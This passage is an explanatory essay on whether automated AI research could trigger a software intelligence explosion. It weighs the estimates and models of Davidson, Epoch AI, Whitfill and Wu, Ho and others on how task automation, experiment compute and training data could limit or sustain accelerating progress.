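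Several sectors can pass the test together even if each would fail alone. Suppose a 1% improvement in software leads to a further 0.8% improvement in software, and the same is true of chips. Neither sector can sustain accelerating growth on its own. But if a 1% improvement in each also adds 0.3% to the other, each sector improves by a further 1.1% in total, and growth accelerates. In a simulation based on recent trends in AI, Davidson and colleagues automate all software research and only 5% of research in other sectors, and simulated growth becomes infinite within six years.

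Bottlenecks make this harder because f no longer stays constant. When σ is below 1, f measures how much research effort rises with AI labour, and it falls as AI labour piles up around the remaining human tasks. If u is the share of tasks that still need people, A is AI labour and L is human labour, and both spread evenly over their own tasks, the CES function gives

(1−f)/f = (u/(1−u))^(1/σ) · (A/L)^((1−σ)/σ).

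More AI labour per human raises the right-hand side, and a shorter tail lowers it. The two effects cancel if the ratio of unautomated to automated tasks, u/(1−u), falls by (1−σ)% for every 1% rise in AI labour per human. If the ratio falls at least this fast, the bottleneck gets no tighter, and a feedback loop that was strong enough at the start stays strong enough. In this sense, Davidson and colleagues find that bottlenecks do not overturn their result if automation advances fast enough.

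A tail of 10% means there is one unautomated task for every nine automated ones. If σ = 0.5 and AI labour per human rises tenfold, that ratio must fall by a factor of √10, which leaves a tail of about 3.4%. The table shows how small the tail must become after larger increases.

| Rise in AI labour per human | Tail needed at σ = 0.3 | At σ = 0.5 | At σ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 2.2% | 3.4% | 8.1% |
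| 1,000 times | 0.09% | 0.35% | 5.3% |
| 1,000,000 times | 0.0007% | 0.01% | 2.7% |

If each task once took an equal share of a 40-hour week, a tail of 3.4% is about 80 minutes of work and a tail of 0.01% is about 16 seconds. These figures also assume that people can move to the remaining tasks. If they cannot, a tenfold rise in AI labour at σ = 0.5 requires a tail of about 1.2%.

By Jones and Tonetti's figures for private business, the ratio of unautomated to automated tasks has fallen by about 3% a year since 1950. At σ = 0.5, that is fast enough to keep up with AI labour per human growing by 6% a year. If a laboratory's AI labour grew tenfold in a year, the ratio would have to fall by 68% in that year, far faster than it has fallen historically. However, each further tenfold rise requires AI to take over fewer additional tasks. The first requires 6.6% of all tasks and the second another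 2.3%, although these later tasks may be the hardest.

Progress can accelerate for a while even if the tail shrinks more slowly than this, because the condition is sufficient but not necessary. If a laboratory starts with f·r well above 1, f can fall some way before the loop becomes too weak. The condition also concerns self-sustaining acceleration. A bounded surge can happen even if the tail doesn't shrink, and by Benjamin Jones's formula it could be very large if people can move to the remaining tasks.

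If AI can never do some task, the condition must eventually fail, because the tail stops shrinking while AI labour keeps growing. The same is true if people choose to keep a task for themselves, such as approving the deployment of a new model. How soon the condition fails depends on the size of the task. Starting from a tail of 10% at σ = 0.5, a permanent tail of 1% would break the condition after AI labour per human had grown about 120-fold, while a permanent tail of 0.01% would break it only after more than millionfold growth.

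## Whether compute remains a bottleneck when every task is automated

Suppose AI can do every task a human researcher does. The AI researchers will have plenty of ideas, but they will still need computing power to test them, known as experiment compute. Automating a laboratory's research staff enormously increases its labour but doesn't increase its experiment compute. If the two are complements, the shortage of compute will hold back research, just as the last human tasks did before.

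The problem is most serious for a software intelligence explosion, in which better algorithms alone drive progress while the stock of hardware stays fixed. The best-known version of the argument is in *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* (2025), by Epoch AI, a group that studies trends in AI. Epoch AI knew of no good estimate of σ for AI research, so it used the value for labour and capital in US manufacturing, which is about 0.7. It concluded that a value this low would make a software explosion "fizzle out after less than an order of magnitude" of improvement in efficiency. It also noted that, among the kinds of software it had studied, AI had both the fastest growth in experiment compute and the fastest software progress, each increasing around three- to fourfold a year. It acknowledged that all this evidence was of low quality.

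Tom Davidson wasn't sure how Epoch AI had reached its figure, so in his 2025 note for Forethought he reconstructed the argument with the CES function, giving labour and compute equal weight. The table shows how much faster research goes when labour grows but compute stays fixed.

| σ | ρ | 10 times the labour | 1,000 times | 1,000,000 times | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.71 | −0.4 | 2.4 | 4.9 | 5.6 | 5.7 |
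| 0.83 | −0.2 | 2.8 | 10 | 24 | 32 |
| 0.91 | −0.1 | 3.0 | 18 | 109 | 1,024 |
| 1 | 0 | 3.2 | 32 | 1,000 | none |

The value Epoch AI borrowed is close to the one in the top row and gives a ceiling of about 6. Davidson reports that economists' estimates of ρ range from −1.2 to −0.15, which puts the ceiling between about 2 and 100.

A ceiling on research speed makes progress fizzle only if research also has diminishing returns. Without them, if algorithms normally become three times as efficient each year, a laboratory working six times as fast would make them ten times as efficient in about four months. If r is 1, however, efficiency doubles only when cumulative research effort doubles. If research effort then jumps to six times its old level and stays there, the first tenfold gain takes 16 months and the second almost 14 years. With a ceiling of 32 times instead of six, they take three months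 and two and a half years. Epoch AI's conclusion is therefore reasonable if σ is about 0.7 and experiments never need less compute.

### Getting more out of the same chips

In *From AGI to Superintelligence*, Aschenbrenner calls limited compute probably the most important bottleneck. He accepts that a million times more research effort won't make progress a million times faster, but he doubts that automated researchers would fail to find a way to use their compute at least ten times better. In the CES model with equal weights, a tenfold speed-up requires σ to be at least about 0.77. That is higher than Epoch AI's 0.7, but the difference is small compared with the uncertainty in any estimate of σ for AI research.

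Aschenbrenner's case rests on several ways to save compute. Colleagues at AI laboratories told him that avoiding silly bugs, getting experiments right the first time and running only the most informative ones would reduce the compute needed for most projects by a factor of three to ten. Automated researchers might also learn to predict the outcome of a large experiment from its first 1%, and they could skip much of the compute-intensive testing that laboratories now do to confirm small gains.

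He also expects researchers to learn a lot from small experiments. Training the original transformer took only eight GPUs and a few days. By the time AI automates research, he estimates, one training cluster could run 100,000 experiments at the scale of GPT-4 in a year. But these would help only if their results still held for the much larger models the cluster could train. The savings from careful work are more certain, but a laboratory can make them only once, so they support a bounded surge better than continuing acceleration.

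Five researchers at leading AI companies gave a similar answer in interviews for Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025). The interviewers asked them to imagine replacing each employee with 30 digital copies, each thinking 30 times faster. The researchers expected compute for experiments to become a bottleneck, but thought AI could probably get much more insight out of it.

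Aschenbrenner's friend James Bradbury offered a real-world test of whether extra researchers greatly speed up progress. Tens of thousands of academics work on machine learning, but perhaps a thousand people inside the AI labs produce most of the progress in frontier algorithms. Bradbury thinks the academics contribute so little because they don't have enough compute.

Aschenbrenner replies that only a few thousand of the academics are comparable to laboratory staff, and that until recently most did not work on language models. Those who did lacked the laboratories' private knowledge, so they often compared their ideas with badly tuned baselines. This weakens Bradbury's example, because academics lack several things at once and the example can't separate their effects. Aschenbrenner also mentions a rumour that Google DeepMind had far more experiment compute than OpenAI without pulling ahead.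 If true, that would show only that compute is not enough on its own.

Time is a related limit. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) notes that a training run can take three months or more. Aschenbrenner suggests that a laboratory could either do only a few large runs during an explosion or give up a tenfold efficiency gain to finish a run in days.

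### Whether the borrowed numbers fit AI research

Davidson thinks σ is higher in AI research than in manufacturing. One of his reasons is that economists usually estimate σ from cases where the ratio of labour to capital varies by a factor of about two, while an intelligence explosion would change that ratio by many orders of magnitude. This is a good reason to distrust the estimates but not to raise them, because σ could just as well be lower outside the observed range.

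He has better grounds for raising the estimates. Estimates over longer periods tend to be higher, perhaps because firms need time to reorganise around a newly plentiful input, and fast AI researchers might reorganise in weeks. The estimates also measure the effect of more workers, not of smarter or faster ones. In a survey he cites, eight AI researchers guessed how much faster progress would be if every researcher were as good as their company's best instead of its median. Their median answer was six times.

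Davidson also thinks the implied ceilings are too low. He considers a maximum speed-up below 10 implausible and one below 30 somewhat implausible, so he expects ρ to be between −0.2 and 0. He bases this judgement on conversations with researchers about what they could do with unlimited labour, and a sceptic can still accept a low ceiling. He also says that values in this range give similar results early in an explosion. The table only partly supports this, because 1,000 times the labour makes research 10 times faster at ρ = −0.2 and 32 times faster at ρ = 0.

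Ryan Greenblatt objects that the model is calibrated as if today's mix of labour and compute were a balanced starting point. If one slow researcher, Bob, had all of today's compute, the same formula with a ceiling of four would imply that billions of superintelligences could never go more than four times faster than Bob, but today's human researchers already exceed that limit.

The formula also limits how much extra compute can help a fixed staff. Greenblatt estimates that experiment compute has grown by about eight orders of magnitude in 13 years and research labour by only three or four. If σ were low, laboratories should now be spending a shrinking share of their budgets on chips, but they are not.

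Davidson defends the starting point by noting that laboratories spend heavily on both researchers and chips, so neither can yet be a hard bottleneck. But he accepts that the historical evidence counts against a low σ. Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill estimated in 2025 that compute accounts for about two thirds of research spending. Using that share as compute's weight lowers the three ceilings in the table from 5.7, 32 and 1,024 to 2.8, 7.6 and 58.

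### Whether experiments get cheaper

Davidson's most important reply is that better algorithms let a laboratory run more experiments on the same chips. If a better algorithm halves the compute needed to train a model of a given ability, the laboratory can run twice as many experiments on models of that ability.

Better algorithms can remove the compute ceiling altogether. Let A be the efficiency of algorithms, K the chips for experiments and C the chips that run AI researchers. Effective experiment compute is A·K, and research labour is proportional to A·C. With K and C fixed, doubling A doubles both inputs, which doubles the output of the CES function for any value of σ. Progress then accelerates if r is above 1, the same condition as when labour is the only input. The argument requires the same improvements to reduce the compute needed for both experiments and AI researchers. This is plausible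 but not certain, because experiments mostly use compute to train models, while AI researchers mostly use it to run trained ones.

The argument fails if useful experiments have to grow along with the largest models. Suppose an experiment is informative only if it uses at least 1% as much compute as the laboratory's largest training run. The number of such experiments the laboratory can run then depends on the ratio of experiment compute to training compute, which better algorithms leave unchanged. More labour doesn't increase that number, so σ matters again.

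Davidson replies that researchers might learn to extrapolate from ever smaller experiments. He also points out that over the past decade training runs have grown faster than the world's supply of AI compute. The world can therefore run fewer near-frontier experiments than before, yet algorithmic progress has not slowed. But the world total is a poor guide to individual laboratories, since a laboratory can keep running the same number of near-frontier experiments if its total compute budget grows as fast as its largest model. A laboratory could also stop building larger models for a while and use its efficiency gains to run more experiments and more AI researchers, though these researchers would be no smarter than before.

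Some evidence suggests that large experiments are needed. Josephson's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* reports research from the University of Chicago's XLab, which found that the improvements that help most at scale also take the most compute to find and validate. Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5, has described many changes that look good at small scale but not at large scale.

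Davidson thinks a laboratory may not need such improvements, because it has several routes to better AI and needs only one of them to work. It could design better experiments, build better tools around existing models or collect better data. But a route may soon stop yielding gains. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, give the example of low-level chip code that runs at 50% of its maximum efficiency and so can improve only twofold. They also show that if two necessary processes each use compute, improving only one brings smaller and smaller gains, so growth speeds up and then stalls until the other improves too.

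### Evidence from the laboratories

Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu made the first direct estimate of σ for frontier AI research in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*. They collected 27 company-years of data on staff, wages, compute and compute prices at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They estimated σ by comparing the rise in compute per employee with the fall in the price of compute relative to wages.

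With compute itself as the input, the estimate of σ was 2.58. Compute had become much cheaper relative to staff, and laboratories had bought so much more of it that its share of their spending rose, as one would expect if the two were substitutes. With the number of near-frontier experiments as the input instead, the estimate was −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a σ of zero would mean that extra labour is useless without extra experiments. As AI models grew, each near-frontier experiment became more expensive relative to staff, yet laboratories kept paying for them.

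The two estimates of σ conflict because laboratories may have bought more compute either because it was cheap or because they needed it to keep up with larger models. Controlling for the size of training runs changes the estimate completely. This counts against the first explanation, because the control should not change σ if compute itself were the right input.

The data are too weak to settle the question. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption makes the number of near-frontier experiments almost constant. Cunningham and colleagues cite a different estimate, in which final training runs used only 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute that year and experiments used the rest. In one of Whitfill and Wu's checks, calculating compute prices differently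 lowered their first estimate from 2.58 to 0.89. They call the results qualitatively similar, but the new estimate is below 1 instead of above it, although the data can't distinguish it from 1. With equal weights, an estimate of 0.89 would put the ceiling at around 300.

Even if σ is 1, progress might not accelerate. Chan and colleagues report that Ho and Whitfill's central estimates of r for three areas of AI research are between 1.2 and 1.9, high enough for progress to accelerate if labour were the only input. But if compute accounts for two thirds of research effort and experiments still need as much compute as before, the effective r is only a third as large, between 0.4 and 0.6. Progress then slows down, even though it has no ceiling.

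Ho and Whitfill think experiments would help more than more modelling. A laboratory could randomly assign compute budgets to researchers and compare what they discover. It could also test how often improvements found in small models carry over to large ones. The most informative tests would be expensive, because checking whether an idea works at the frontier takes a frontier-sized training run.

Cunningham and colleagues suggest directly measuring how much improvements in AI raise research productivity, which doesn't require knowing σ. They calculate that progress would sustain its own acceleration if each one-point rise in the Epoch Capabilities Index made research at least 15% more productive. They roughly estimate that the gain has been 9% per point since coding agents arrived, and they think it is rising. If compute became a bottleneck, each further point would raise productivity by less.

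### Gains that need larger training runs

Compute may also limit progress after researchers have found a good idea. Anson Ho's 2026 analysis for Epoch AI compares the transformer with the LSTM, an older design for language models. At a small training scale, the transformer needed 6.3 times less compute to reach the same performance. With 30 times more compute, its advantage grew to 26 times. Extrapolated to 10^23 operations, about a third of what OpenAI used to train GPT-3 in 2020, the advantage exceeds 20,000 times.

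Much of what looks like a steady flow of discoveries may therefore come from applying a few old discoveries to ever larger models. If training compute stopped growing, those gains would stop too. The evidence is thin, since the extrapolation covers five orders of magnitude. Ho also thinks better data explains much of the progress. Data improvements may depend less on scale.

Ho's analysis also offers some support for an explosion. His best guess is that the compute needed for a given ability falls about tenfold a year, while earlier estimates of r assumed threefold. Faster progress from the same research effort implies a higher r. Ho still ended up considering a software intelligence explosion less likely than he had before.

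In Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026), Davidson writes that if progress would be half as fast with training compute held constant, r would halve. He says this "could very plausibly block" a software intelligence explosion. Halving Ho and Whitfill's estimates of r gives 0.6 to 0.95, all below 1.

In his 2025 note, Davidson put the chance of a software intelligence explosion despite compute bottlenecks at 10–40%. He defined such an explosion as effective training compute rising by at least five orders of magnitude in less than a year without more hardware. Ho puts the chance of five orders of magnitude of software progress in a year at about 15%, so he and Davidson may disagree only slightly.

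Five orders of magnitude is a high threshold. In the earlier example with r at 1, even a ceiling of 1,024 would allow only about three orders of magnitude in the first year. Reaching five almost certainly requires experiments to need less compute as algorithms improve, so the dispute over near-frontier experiments matters more than the exact value of σ.

### Training data as a second scarce input

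AI also needs data to learn from. Reed (2026) argues in *The Goodhart Singularity* that AI gets good at what it can practise, and that laboratories lack the data for it to practise most things. The internet contains the work itself for programming but only descriptions of the work for most other jobs, and learning more efficiently from each example does not help when there are no examples.

Reed doubts that simulation can fill the gap, because an AI that does not understand a task cannot tell whether its simulated practice is making it better. He notes that even in programming, software maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that automated graders accept on a popular benchmark. Some information also does not exist until customers or opponents react to what the AI does.

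This is mainly an argument that automated AI research would not quickly produce AI that is superhuman at everything else. A laboratory can practise AI research on itself, and Chan and colleagues note that AI agents can quickly test whether a change worked. But Reed also told the news site Transformer, in *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, that AI research includes skills nobody has properly recorded, such as research taste and running enormous computing clusters. He suspects that even if every employee of the chipmaker TSMC wore a camera, developers would need months of recordings to begin, and their first attempt would fail. He expects such frictions to add several years.

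Davidson replied in September 2026 that software progress means getting the same ability from less compute and less data, so an explosion doesn't have to rely on ever more data. He also distinguished a trained model from the method used to train it. The AlphaZero learning algorithm mastered both chess and Go, even though a model trained on chess plays Go badly. If automated researchers found an algorithm that learned as efficiently as people do, 1,000 workers in each job could record 300 years of experience in four months.

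Davidson concedes that progress would get harder in two ways. Developers now improve their data largely by drawing on human experts, who will have less to teach once AI surpasses them. AI will also have to learn new techniques without the millions of human-written explanations and examples from which it learned the old ones. He expects these problems to make an explosion take at most twice as long. Even if every step takes 50% longer, each can still take less time than the one before.

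That holds only if the handicap stays about the same. It could grow if each new technique takes AI further from anything people have written about, or shrink if AI learns to learn from fewer examples. Davidson also accepts that missing data could significantly delay the automation of AI research, which would lengthen the tail. For the later shortage, he proposes that AI create its own training data by thinking for longer and building harder practice tasks. That also takes chips, so in a software intelligence explosion it would compete with experiments for the same fixed supply.
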